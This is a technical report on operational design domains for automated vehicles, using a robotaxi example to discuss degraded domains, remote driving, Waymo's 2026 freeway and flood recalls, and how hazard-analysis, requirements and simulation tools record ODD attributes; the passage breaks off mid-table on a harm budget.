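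Suppose a stone damages one of the taxi's sensors and cuts its detection range in heavy rain from 40 m to 25 m. The stopping-distance formula for a wet road gives a new maximum speed of about 44 km/h, so the taxi could carry on at 40. If $D(s)$ is the restricted domain for vehicle state $s$, and $c$ is the current operational domain, the taxi has three cases to consider:

- If $c$ and the rest of the route lie inside $D(s)$, it can finish the trip.
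- If $c$ lies inside $D(s)$ but part of the route does not, it needs another route or a good place to end the trip.
- If $c$ lies outside $D(s)$, it has to seek a minimal risk condition at once.

All this depends on the taxi detecting that its range has fallen. A camera that has stopped working is easy to detect, but one that has been knocked two degrees out of alignment may keep producing sharp pictures of the wrong place.

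Osborne and Hawkins extend the idea to changes in the environment, so their reduced domain applies whether or not a component has failed. This makes sense because fog that cuts the detection range to 25 m calls for the same speed as a damaged sensor with that range. But when the fog lifts, the taxi can return to its full ODD, whereas a taxi with a damaged sensor should go to the depot after the trip.

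Koopman and colleagues similarly propose dividing the ODD of a vehicle with no faults into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own way of driving. One might cover driving for long stretches at 50 km/h on a dry road, and another might cover driving slowly and carefully on ice. The taxi's rule of 30 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm/h already works this way.

### When the rules change in mid-drive

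Dividing the ODD into parts creates a new problem when the taxi passes from one part to another. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* examines this problem for a vehicle following another on a highway. The taxi can face the same problem in the city.

Suppose the taxi is following a car at 50 km/h on a dry road. The taxi needs 23 m to stop, including its reaction time, and the car ahead needs 16 m once it starts to brake, so a gap of 7 m is just enough. Then it starts to rain, and the taxi needs 31 m. If the car ahead has better tyres and can still stop in 16 m, the gap should now be 15 m. The taxi is now 8 m too close, although it has done nothing wrong and is still inside its ODD.

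The vehicle can ease off and let the gap grow. At 5 km/h slower than the car ahead, it would gain the missing 8 m in about six seconds. Until then it is violating its own safety rule, and the software has to determine whether that is acceptable. Fraunhofer bases the decision on whether the vehicle could brake hard enough to avoid a collision if the car in front made an emergency stop now, and on how long it will take to be safe again. Fraunhofer derives a threshold for each in line with ISO 26262. If the vehicle meets both thresholds, it continues; otherwise it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

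A test of $c \in D$ would miss this danger, because both the dry road and the wet one are in $D$. The example also shows the danger of driving exactly at a calculated limit. German learners are taught to leave a gap in metres of half their speed in km/h, which is 25 m at 50 km/h. A taxi that followed this rule would have had enough room when the rain began.

### Handing over to a remote driver

Because nobody on board can take over, a company may want a remote operator to drive the taxi through conditions outside its ODD. J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives advice while the ADS keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes over a radio link.

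*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes basing the safety argument for remote driving on the limit described earlier, the vehicle's ability to stop safely by itself. Companies mostly choose where to offer remote driving by network performance. The paper rejects this as the basis for a safety argument because the connection depends on phone masts and network traffic that the manufacturer does not control. A second network reduces the risk but does not remove it.

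Let $M$ be the set of conditions in which the vehicle can stop safely without the link. The operator may then drive the taxi outside $D$, but only inside $M$. This is useful only if $M$ is larger than $D$, so the paper proposes a system dedicated to stopping the vehicle safely. The proposal conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS, but an ADS that has left its ODD is a poor choice for handling an emergency.

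A system that can stop safely among roadworks may still be unable to drive through them. Driving through means following a temporary layout for perhaps 500 m and giving way to diggers, while stopping takes a few seconds and a short stretch of clear road. Other researchers have suggested that the operator always keep such a stretch free ahead of the vehicle. At 20 km/h on a wet road, the taxi would need about 7 m. Keeping that distance clear protects the workers in front but not the taxi's passengers if a lorry is close behind, so $M$ must also account for following traffic. A narrow tunnel with no refuge may have no adequate place to stop, and under this proposal the operator could not drive there.

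### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. It has since withdrawn from freeways more than once because its vehicles drove into roadworks.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 events. On 11 April 2026 one vehicle drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven vehicles in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Transport Topics' *Waymo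 Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no injuries or collisions.

Waymo said that the ADS had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better detection would fix only the first problem, so the new software also changed the priorities and made the vehicle slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down at that point is a good compromise, since a false alarm then delays the vehicle by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop. Waymo also did more to identify planned closures in advance, and made more remote assistance available to a vehicle that entered one.

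Waymo began updating the vehicles on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. The return was apparently gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still reported it as news on 29 July.

The June software did not stop the incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the next recall documents, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. Without the distance driven, it is impossible to tell from these counts whether the software made such incidents rarer.

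California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two events behind the decision. Three vehicles entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Miami and Austin. Before it lets freeway rides resume in California, the DMV wants proof that the vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

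Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company was still working on a remedy and again reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of the month, Waymo was still keeping the vehicles off freeways as an interim solution.

Waymo excluded all freeways, although only those with closed lanes had been a problem. A narrower rule would have required its vehicles to recognise closed lanes, which they had just failed to do, whereas they could use a map to tell whether a road was a freeway. When a company cannot trust its detection of a narrow condition, it has to exclude a broader one that it can check.

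The planned closures in Phoenix were the easiest to avoid, because a company can learn of them before any vehicle sets out. The Bay Area events are harder to prevent in that way. The vehicles had cones in front of them, and even one that recognised the cones could have prioritised another hazard. Remote assistance would not reliably have helped either, because a vehicle that has not detected that it is in a closed lane has no basis for requesting it.

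Waymo's other recall filed that day concerned people directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo could hardly have kept its vehicles from encountering officers by changing a map, and it had already completed a software update for the problem on 6 November.

### Waymo and floodwater

Waymo's flood recall is a clearer example of a failed response, because the vehicle detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Four days later, the company's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

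On the day of the incident, Waymo modified what it calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. It could do this within hours because neither change required the vehicle to perceive anything new. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

These restrictions depend on predicting where water will collect. In the San Francisco storm of 18 November, several vehicles got stuck despite Waymo's preparations. The one on Oak Street did stop before the water, as the April vehicle should have done. But a vehicle that detects a flood only when it reaches the edge may have no good place left to stop. It would need to detect the rising water a street earlier, while it can still turn off.

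## What existing safety tools record about the operating environment

After the flood in April 2026, Waymo took only hours to change where its vehicles could drive. A company that changes an ODD also has to find every hazard analysis, requirement and test that relied on the old one. Engineers keep these in specialised programs or in documents and spreadsheets. Whether they can find the affected ones depends largely on how those tools record rain, light and roads.

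### Six tests

Researchers have described much of what a tool should do with an ODD, though usually only one or two needs at a time. Taken together, these needs amount to six tests:

1. Typed values: can the tool store an attribute as a number with a unit, or as a choice from a fixed list, instead of free text? In the formal version of an ODD by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, every attribute has a unit and a constraint.
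2. Links: can an engineer connect the attribute to the hazards, causes and requirements that depend on it? The same formal version has a relation between events in the hazard analysis and ODD attributes.
3. Coverage: can the tool calculate which part of the ODD an analysis has examined?
4. Change: if someone alters the ODD, can the tool show which work they have to redo? Skoglund and colleagues want an impact analysis for every update. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management*, from a German software-engineering institute, adds that this takes a model of the domain, a model of the safety work, and a way to compare elements by their meaning.
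5. Detail: can one analysis use "wet road" and another "standing water on worn asphalt", while the tool keeps track of how the two relate? Hillen and Reich argued that no single description suits every analysis.
6. Exchange: can the tool pass the description to simulators and to the software that monitors conditions on the road, and take results back?

Many safety tools let companies add fields and write scripts, so with enough work a company could probably make most of them pass most of the tests. A tool that needs this extra work gets only a partial pass.

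One hazard is enough to show how the tools differ. The taxi fails to see a pedestrian in heavy rain at night, although nothing in it has broken. Heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm/h in Khastgir's bands, and the taxi's ODD allows rain up to 10 mm/h, so the hazard can occur inside the ODD.

### Hazard tables

A HARA tool is essentially a table with one row for each hazardous event. Ansys' *Domain Specific Aspects of the Hazard Analysis* lists the default columns in medini analyze, a commercial safety analysis program. The taxi's row might contain these entries:

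| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | City street |
| Road conditions | Wet |
| Environment | Heavy rain at night |
| Traffic and people | Pedestrian crossing |
| Malfunctioning behaviour | Taxi does not brake |
| Severity, exposure, controllability | S3, E2, C3 |
| ASIL | B |

The engineer records rain in the environment column by choosing from a drop-down list. The list keeps the wording consistent between engineers, but the entry contains no number. If the company raises its rain limit from 10 to 40 mm/h, the row still reads "heavy rain" because both figures fall in the heavy band, and nothing in it shows that the engineer assumed 10 mm/h.

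The malfunction, hazard and safety goal are references that an engineer can follow to objects elsewhere in the project, but the rain is only text in a cell. The table also has no column to explain that rain matters because it shortens the distance at which the taxi can detect a person.

Text entries can also hide an underestimate of exposure. ISO 26262's guidance gives E2 to situations that make up less than 1% of driving time, which might include heavy rain at night. That rating is fair if the taxi overlooks pedestrians only in such weather, but it may also overlook them in fog, low sun and many other conditions, each with its own row. Twenty non-overlapping rows that each describe just under 1% of driving time would together account for nearly 20%, which is E4 and level D. A program could detect which rows overlap and add up the rest if the conditions were stored as typed values, but with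 text entries a person has to notice the problem.

Some HARA tools measure a kind of coverage. Ansys' *Using the Situation Matrix* describes a grid with driving situations down the side and malfunctions across the top. A tick shows that the hazard table contains that pair. Ticking an empty cell adds a row to the table, so the tick appears before anyone has assessed the severity. An empty cell can mean either that the engineers skipped the pair or that they considered it and found no hazard. SystemWeaver's *Identifying Hazardous Events with Coverage Matrix* describes a better arrangement, in which an engineer can record a non-hazardous event or mark the pair as not applicable.

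Even when every cell in the grid has a tick, the situations may cover only part of the ODD. Suppose a catalogue has 40 situations, each of which fixes three of the taxi's twelve attributes (heavy rain, night and a wet road, for example) and leaves nine open. If each attribute has four values, one situation covers $1/4^3 = 1/64$ of the combinations in the ODD, and 40 situations that don't overlap cover 40/64, or 62.5%. The true share is probably lower, because an engineer who pictured a straight, level street has not considered every value of the nine open attributes.

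### Fault trees and failure-mode tables

Fault tree software may treat every cause as a failure. The example data model in SystemWeaver's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Meta Model and View* defines a fault event as "a failure or error in a system component", which does not cover heavy rain. An engineer could still name an event "heavy rain" and give it a probability. Since SystemWeaver offers the model only as an example, a company could presumably also add a separate type for operating conditions.

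If rain appears in two branches of a fault tree, both branches must refer to the same event for the calculated probability to be right. Suppose a collision requires both late detection and weak braking, each of these requires heavy rain, and 2% of the taxi's encounters happen in heavy rain. If the branches share one event, rain contributes a factor of 0.02 to the probability of a collision. If one engineer has called the event "heavy rain" and another "wet weather", the program treats them as independent and multiplies 0.02 by 0.02, giving 0.0004, which is too low by a factor of fifty.

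Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes in the opposite direction. Engineers take each component, list the ways it can fail, and follow the consequences. According to Ansys' *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, when engineers derive a worksheet from a design model, every entry has to match an element of that model. The taxi's camera therefore has its own row, while rain appears only as a cause of the camera's poor performance, and perhaps again under the lidar and the brakes.

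### STPA tools

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits this hazard better because it doesn't require anything to have failed. Engineers define the losses and hazards, draw the controllers with their commands and feedback, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could lead to them. For the taxi, one unsafe control action would be "the ADS does not command braking when a pedestrian is crossing in heavy rain at night". A loss scenario would be that the camera did not detect the pedestrian and the ADS treated the road as clear.

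In this analysis, the rain belongs to the context that makes the missing command unsafe, but it is usually recorded as part of a sentence in an ordinary document. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) names Microsoft Word and Excel as common tools for STPA and reports a "surprising lack" of dedicated ones. One exception is a plug-in from the University of Stuttgart, which its developers demonstrated in a case study involving BMW.

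Raeisdanaei and colleagues offer a free alternative in which engineers write the analysis as Python code. A hazard is an object that contains the system, the unsafe condition and a list of losses. The losses are separate objects, so a program can trace a hazard to its losses, but the unsafe condition is a string of text. An engineer who knows Python could add a numerical field for rainfall in a few minutes, though it would take longer for a whole company to agree on what to put in it.

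Text becomes hard to manage as the analysis grows. In an example from the same paper, a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. If the rain limit changed, someone would have to search all 400 entries for "rain", "wet", "spray", "poor visibility" and any other terms their colleagues used.

### Requirements managers and safety-case editors

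The company might derive this requirement from the hazard analysis: "At night, in rain of up to 10 mm/h, the ADS shall detect a pedestrian at a distance of at least 40 m." The rain limit is now a number, but it is still written as part of a sentence.

Requirements management tools are databases for requirements written as sentences. Following ISO 26262, Skoglund and colleagues want each safety requirement to have a unique identifier, a status, a level of criticality, a clear scope and an owner. A database is a sensible place to keep these details, and it can also hold links. No Magic, which makes systems-modelling software, describes how to use trace links to see what a proposed change to a requirement would affect. MathWorks' *Perform an Impact Analysis* explains how to find the design files linked to a requirements document and the tests to run after a change.

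The taxi company could take advantage of this by storing "rainfall at most 10 mm/h" as a separate item and linking it to everything that depends on it. This is probably the cheapest improvement for most companies, since it needs no new software. However, the links have to be complete, and they do not record how each item depends on the limit. If the company raises the limit to 20 mm/h, its braking tests at 10 mm/h no longer cover the ODD. If it lowers the limit to 8 mm/h, those tests remain valid, but the taxi will pull over more often, so someone has to reassess the risk of stopping. A tool that only follows links would flag the same items in both cases, which is why Fraunhofer IESE asks for a comparison of meanings.

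Safety-case editors often show the argument as a diagram. One common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, has a separate kind of box for context. A context box would typically name the document that contains the taxi's rain limit, such as "ODD, version 3". The pedestrian hazard would appear lower down, as a claim that the taxi detects people in all permitted weather, supported by test reports.

If a box in a safety-case diagram contains only the name of the ODD document, an engineer can replace version 3 with version 4 and leave every claim unchanged. The diagram will look complete even if version 4 permits four times as much rain. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (2024) treats the ODD as the basis for system-level requirements, testing and the safety case, so an unnoticed change could affect all three. Some editors may handle such changes better.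 NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) introduces a toolset that automates parts of safety-case development, but how the toolset represents the operating environment is unverified.

### A closer look at medini analyze

Unlike an ordinary hazard table, medini analyze has a place to record rain. Ansys' *Safety of the Intended Function (SOTIF)* describes two kinds of object for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A limitation is a weakness in the design, such as a sensor's limited performance, and engineers can attach it to a component or function. A triggering condition is a separate object that engineers can use as a cause of a limitation or failure.

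Ansys' *System Weakness Analysis (SWA)* links limitations, triggering conditions and effects in an adapted FMEA table. In its example, a camera has a nominal range of view and two limitations, "reduced" and "massively reduced" range, with different triggering conditions and slightly different effects. For the taxi, the limitation might be "detects pedestrians only within 40 m", with "heavy rain at night" as its triggering condition and a late brake command as its effect. This entry records why the rain is dangerous.

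The links are the strongest part of the program. Fault trees and FMEA tables can both refer to a triggering condition, and according to Ansys' *Failure and Weakness Collections*, choosing an item from a collection as a cause creates a reference to it. Several analyses can therefore share one "heavy rain" condition, which helps prevent the fiftyfold error described earlier. However, when an engineer drags an item from a collection into a fault tree, the program does not derive its probability, so the engineer has to set it at the event. If the company moves to a city with twice as much heavy rain, someone has to update the probabilities at those events.

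The hazard table is less well connected. It stores "heavy rain" as an entry in a drop-down list, separate from the triggering condition of that name, which the fault tree takes from a collection. By default, an engineer could rename or delete one without affecting the other. Ansys' *Profiling mechanism* describes how a company can remedy this by adding a column to the hazard table whose cells refer to objects elsewhere in the project, including triggering conditions.

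The main obstacle to typed values is that custom properties have no numerical type. A property can hold text, true or false, a reference, a date, or a value that a script derives from other data. A company can restrict a text property to a fixed list, such as "dry" or "wet", but it would have to store "10 mm/h" as text. A script might be able to extract the number, but the company would have to write the script and make sure that everyone typed the limit in the same way.

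Medini gives partial help with changes. Ansys' *Dependency Viewer* explains how an engineer can select an element and see everything related to it, to a chosen depth. Starting from "heavy rain at night", this might lead to the camera's limitation, then to a fault tree, then to a safety goal. Ansys' *Traceability* also describes a search for dangling links, which are missing the element at one end. This search will find the links left behind if someone deletes the triggering condition, but it won't flag a change in the condition's description from 10 to 40 mm/h of rain, because both ends of each link still exist.

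A team that needs different levels of detail can give each hazard analysis its own catalogue of situations and keep several collections of triggering conditions. The team has to record for itself that "standing water" in one catalogue is a case of "wet road" in another. PTC's *Efficiently manage functional safety with Ansys Medini Analyze* describes an add-on that can generate separate safety projects for vehicles with different features. This could suit a company with a snow-capable taxi in one city and an ordinary one in another, provided someone has already worked out which hazards apply to each.

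Ansys medini exchanges data mostly with other engineering databases. Its manual has chapters on connecting to DOORS, Jama, Polarion and Codebeamer, which manage requirements, and on formats for exchanging fault trees and FMEA tables, but none on ODDs, scenarios or driving simulation. In March 2026 Ansys announced a two-way connection to a program for chip safety, which will help people design the taxi's processors but not choose its rain limit.

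Medini therefore passes the test for links and partly passes those for typed values, coverage, change and detail. Its documentation does not indicate that it can exchange an ODD with a simulator or a vehicle. However, the chapter on SOTIF still describes ISO 21448 as a specification that has yet to become a standard, and ISO published the standard in 2022. Medini may have gained features that the chapter omits, so this assessment may be slightly harsh.

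### Test and simulation platforms

In Applied Intuition's software for testing automated vehicles, the ODD is a version-controlled definition that a company can write from scratch or import (*ODD Taxonomy*, 2024). Users tag test cases, simulations and recorded drives with its attributes. They can add the tags by hand, use rules to derive them from simulation data, or use machine-learning models to tag camera or lidar recordings.

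With such tags, the taxi company could find every nighttime test with a pedestrian in rain between 7.6 and 10 mm/h. The results depend on accurate tags. If a model labels a drive in heavy rain as light rain, any failure during that drive will count against the wrong part of the ODD.

*Closing the Gaps* (Viswanadha, 2025) describes the company's software dashboard for coverage, which divides the ODD into cells. Low or missing values show where tests are scarce. Since nobody can test every speed or temperature, engineers group continuous values into bins. A wide bin can hide missing tests near a limit. If one bin contains all permitted rain above 7.6 mm/h, a thousand simulations at 8 mm/h will fill it, although none tested the taxi at 10 mm/h.

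Foretellix, another maker of test software, writes the ODD in the language of OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's scenario standard. According to Foretellix's *Under the Hood*, engineers first define a taxonomy, then set constraints on its attributes. Because the ODD and the scenarios use the same language, a scenario can import the ODD and check the vehicle against it. The taxi company could simulate rain that rises from 5 to 12 mm/h and check that the taxi reaches a safe state. The software combines coverage from simulations, test tracks and road driving. Foretellix warns against marking rain, highways and daylight as covered separately when the vehicle will encounter them in combination.

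Neither company describes a link to hazard analyses. Applied Intuition does connect ODD attributes to requirements, and Viswanadha says that risk assessments should help a team decide when it has tested enough. He also recommends linking coverage decisions to regulatory or business requirements. But an engineer still can't tell from the dashboard whether a cell contains a known triggering condition. The cell for heavy rain at night might contain 5,000 simulations even though nobody has analyzed what could go wrong there. Vendors' blog posts are weak evidence that a feature is missing, although vendors usually mention features that would help sell their product.

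ASAM has described what the connection could look like. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers*, an annex to OpenSCENARIO 2.0, begins with a finding from a SOTIF analysis and turns it into simulations. For the taxi, the main steps would be:

1. Describe the moment just before the accident: a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead.
2. Remove unnecessary details. For example, would a cyclist cause the same problem?
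3. Specify the context, which ASAM defines as a subset of the ODD: a city street at night, in rain of 7.6 to 10 mm/h.
4. Define a condition for the simulator to watch for, such as a gap of less than 1 m while the taxi is moving faster than 10 km/h.
5. Add further details, find out which parameters affect the result, and run variants.

The reverse workflow would be even more useful. An engineer logs an incident from a simulation, identifies the relevant parameters, and exports the context, the triggering conditions and the hazardous behaviour to a SOTIF analysis tool. If the taxi began missing pedestrians at 9 mm/h, the people who maintain the fault tree would find out. ASAM keeps the export step in a newer edition of the standard.

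However, these describe what users should be able to do. The workflow specifies no file format for the export. It includes an estimate of how often the triggering condition occurs, but notes that this usually requires outside data. A company could use a spreadsheet, because medini analyze can import collections from Excel, but the finding would then arrive as a named triggering condition with a description, and the 9 mm/h would again be stored as text.

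### How the tools compare

The test platforms provide a typed ODD with measurable coverage, which is the most obvious gap in the safety tools, but they do not connect it to hazards. Medini analyze connects conditions to hazards but has no numerical attributes and no described link to a simulator. If the taxi company bought both, it would still have two descriptions of the same rain, and someone would have to keep them consistent. Research prototypes such as Fraunhofer's safeTbox try to combine the two approaches.

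In the comparison, "none described" means the vendor's documentation mentions no such function, and "unverified" means the evidence is inconclusive. The entries for requirements managers rest on general descriptions of impact analysis, and the capabilities of DOORS, Jama and Polarion are unverified.

| Tool class | Typed values | Links | Coverage | Change | Detail | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
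| HARA tables | Partly: fixed lists | Partly: rain and hazard share a row | Partly: pairs of situations and malfunctions | Partly: search by wording | Partly: separate catalogues | Unverified |
| Fault tree and FMEA tools | Unverified | Partly: rain as a named cause | Unverified | Partly: where causes are shared | Unverified | Unverified |
| STPA tools | No: text, in the Python framework | Partly: hazards to losses, not to attributes | Unverified | Partly: version control | Unverified | Unverified |
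| Requirements managers | Unverified | Yes, if engineers create them | Unverified | Partly: follows links | Unverified | Unverified |
| Safety-case editors | Unverified | Partly: context boxes | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Medini analyze | Partly: fixed lists, no numbers | Yes | Partly: Situation Matrix | Partly: dependency viewer | Partly: separate catalogues | None described for simulators or vehicles |
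| Test and simulation platforms | Yes | Partly: tests and requirements, not hazards | Yes, for tests | Partly: version control | Unverified | Partly: simulators; vehicle monitors unverified |

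## Whether the gap lies in tools, methods or organisations

The case against existing safety tools has four steps:

1. A company cannot deploy an ADS safely without analysing its ODD.
2. This analysis needs links between many work products, including hazard analyses, requirements, training data, tests and the safety case.
3. Safety tools do not hold these links.
4. Engineers therefore keep track of the links by hand or not at all.

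The evidence for the four steps is uneven, so better software is not the obvious remedy it would be if all four were right. Some links may be missing for reasons that software cannot fix.

### How well each step holds up

The taxi company needs ODD analysis because without it, it cannot show that the taxi drives safely in all the conditions its ODD allows. A more limited service needs less analysis. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, observe that companies were responding to safety concerns by confining automated vehicles to places such as factory sites, harbours and mines. For a slow vehicle in a fenced harbour, a page of conditions and an experienced supervisor might be enough.

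The links between the ODD and other work matter too, including work outside safety. An interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) explained that the ODD strongly influences what data a company needs. Engineers can sort their camera data by the conditions in the ODD and collect more for any that are missing. If the taxi company raises its rain limit, it may therefore need new training images as well as a new hazard analysis.

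Suppose the company has 30,000 entries covering hazards, requirements and tests. If an engineer needs one minute to decide whether an entry depends on the rain limit, checking them all takes 500 hours. If recorded links narrow the search to 600 entries, checking them takes 10 hours.

Some safety tools can hold these links. Medini analyze can connect a triggering condition to several analyses, and a requirements manager can hold whatever links engineers create. Hazard tables can also be more orderly than their critics suggest. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial HARAs, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. It has separate fields with fixed categories for road layout, weather and visibility, but speeds are text such as "10 kph", and weather has no numerical value. The more defensible criticism is that the commercial tools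 described earlier do not combine measurable ODD attributes with links to hazards.

The last step has the weakest support. Several interview studies report missing documentation and poor traceability, but none measured how engineers trace a change in an ODD or compared teams that use different tools. The step also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Volkswagen has its own program for checking ODD modules, and robotaxi companies may have built much more that outsiders can't see.

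Links may be missing because vendors have been slow to support methods that engineers already agree on, because the methods are too unsettled for vendors to build on, or because the knowledge is scattered among companies and teams that do not share it. The cause matters because buying software will not resolve a disagreement about methods.

### What engineers told researchers

Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people about how their companies define the operating context and derive an ODD from it. Seven worked for parts suppliers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the 13 later took part in a focus group, and the researchers kept only the themes that most of this group supported.

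All 13 interviewees complained that there was no standard format for an ODD. They also worked in different orders. One described starting with a use case, exploring where it takes place, and deriving the ODD from that. Another started with an initial ODD, chose use cases that fitted it, and widened both as the team learned what the system could do. Software that enforced either order would hinder the team that used the other.

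The focus group confirmed 13 problems, and none was a lack of software. The problems included vague phrases such as "good weather conditions", no accepted way to argue that an ODD is complete, and ODDs that were too cautious because nobody knew the right context. One of the 12 suggested improvements was a tool that would take the context, requirements and test cases as input and propose a suitable ODD. This is only weak evidence that the gap lies outside the tools, because the researchers asked about deriving an ODD and not about software.

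Undocumented assumptions may be the most serious of these problems. A developer may assume that the taxi's detection range shrinks steadily as rain increases, when in fact it drops sharply above 12 mm/h. If nobody has written the assumption down, no tool can link it to the rain limit.

For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven groups between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants found it hard to specify requirements in advance and often relied on scenarios and ODDs instead. They also had trouble with traceability, with detecting whether a vehicle was inside or leaving its ODD, and with breaking requirements down for machine-learning components. The last problem makes traceability harder. An engineer can easily link "detect a pedestrian at 40 m in rain" to a set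 of training images, but cannot tell from that link how many rainy images are enough.

The clearest complaint about tools comes from testing. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports on interviews with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden about how they find scenarios that could expose a danger. The interviewees mentioned insufficient tools and platforms, but also insufficient definitions, approaches that were hard to implement, and assessment criteria that were hard to define. Song and colleagues found little collaboration between companies and concluded that no single approach was enough. Better software could help a test team run more scenarios, but the team would still have to decide which ones count as critical.

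These studies are several years old. ISO has since published its ODD standard, and ASAM has released OpenODD, so engineers would probably complain less today about the lack of a standard. But a common format does not show whether an ODD is complete or bring developers into the discussion. The studies also draw heavily on the Swedish car industry, and some researchers worked on more than one of them. Their findings may not apply to a company like Waymo, which develops its own ADS and runs its own service.

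### Whether there is a settled method to build into a tool

Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, looked for methods in published research instead of asking engineers. They used standards and industry reports to work out what industry needs from an ODD. They then matched methods to these needs, and combined the solutions where several addressed the same challenge. They arranged the literature along the V-model, a common development plan that pairs each design stage with a testing stage. An engineer who is writing requirements, for example, can look up the ODD research for that stage.

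Researchers found many open challenges and few established methods. The clearest gap was in change management, which industry needs but lacks methods for. They also saw potential in systematic methods for defining an ODD from existing knowledge.

Their most important conclusion for tool builders supports Hillen and Reich's earlier argument that one ODD description cannot serve every engineering use. The taxi's regulator might want a few pages that a person can read. A hazard analyst needs details such as wet tram rails, a tester needs ranges and frequencies, and the software in the taxi needs quantities that its sensors can measure. A description that included all of this would be too long for the regulator.

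Volkswagen's Richter seems to take the opposite view, telling Autonomous Vehicle International that an ODD should "always tell the same story" however it is transformed. The two positions are compatible if the company keeps one master description and derives a separate view for each use. If the master allows rain up to 10 mm/h, the company can write "moderate and some heavy rain" in the regulator's summary and divide the same range into ten steps in the test plan. But a derived view can only leave out or rearrange what the master contains. When a hazard analyst discovers that wet tram rails matter, someone has to add them to the master and decide which other views should include them. There is no agreed method for this yet.

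Hillen, Reich and Salvi develop ODD methods themselves, so they have some interest in finding gaps. Fraunhofer IESE has a similar interest, since it reports that there is no guidance on choosing the right level of detail and offers consulting on the subject. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no concise and practical ODD description had become established and then proposed one, and researchers usually criticise existing methods when they introduce a new one.

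Still, a broader review supports the same view. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers 51 papers on SOTIF and concludes that companies have to combine several methods and tailor them to each problem. This makes it hard for a vendor to build a standard workflow.

Unsettled methods do not explain every gap, though. Storing "10 mm/h" as a number with a unit, and flagging the entries linked to it when it changes, requires no further research, so here the tools do seem to lag. Some delay is normal, since vendors tend to wait until a method has enough users. Raeisdanaei and colleagues attribute the lack of STPA tools largely to the method being recent, and any vendor waiting for an industry-wide ODD format had none to implement until April 2025.

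### Whether HARA gives useful safety goals

Better links would help little if they led to the wrong safety goals. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the HARA in ISO 26262 does not suit an ADS. It repeats the ESPLANADE project's objections that there are too many driving situations to list and that an ADS influences its own exposure to them. It adds that HARA identifies hazards separately from the situations in which they cause harm, but whether a fault in an ADS is dangerous depends on how the ADS responds. HARA also uses fixed frequencies, although snow depends on the season and pedestrians run into the road more often in some places than others.

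Suppose a fault reduces the taxi's braking on a dry road from 6 to 4 m/s². A human driver who does not know this will brake too late. An ADS that detects the fault can slow from 50 to 42 km/h and still stop within 23 m, the same distance it needed at 50 km/h before the fault. Weak braking therefore need not be a hazard for the taxi unless the ADS fails to detect it.

Their alternative is the ESPLANADE project's budget for harm, which can be written as an inequality. Let $F_j$ be the highest acceptable frequency of harm in class $j$, such as deaths, and let $f_{jk}$ be the frequency with which incidents of type $k$ cause that harm. The company then has to show that

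$$\sum_k f_{jk} < F_j \quad \text{for every class } j.$$

Suppose the taxi company accepts fewer than one death per 100 million hours of driving, and that only three types of incident can be fatal. Its budget might look like this:

| Type of incident | Limit per 100 million hours | Share that are fatal | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi hits a pedestrian at up to 10 km/h | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
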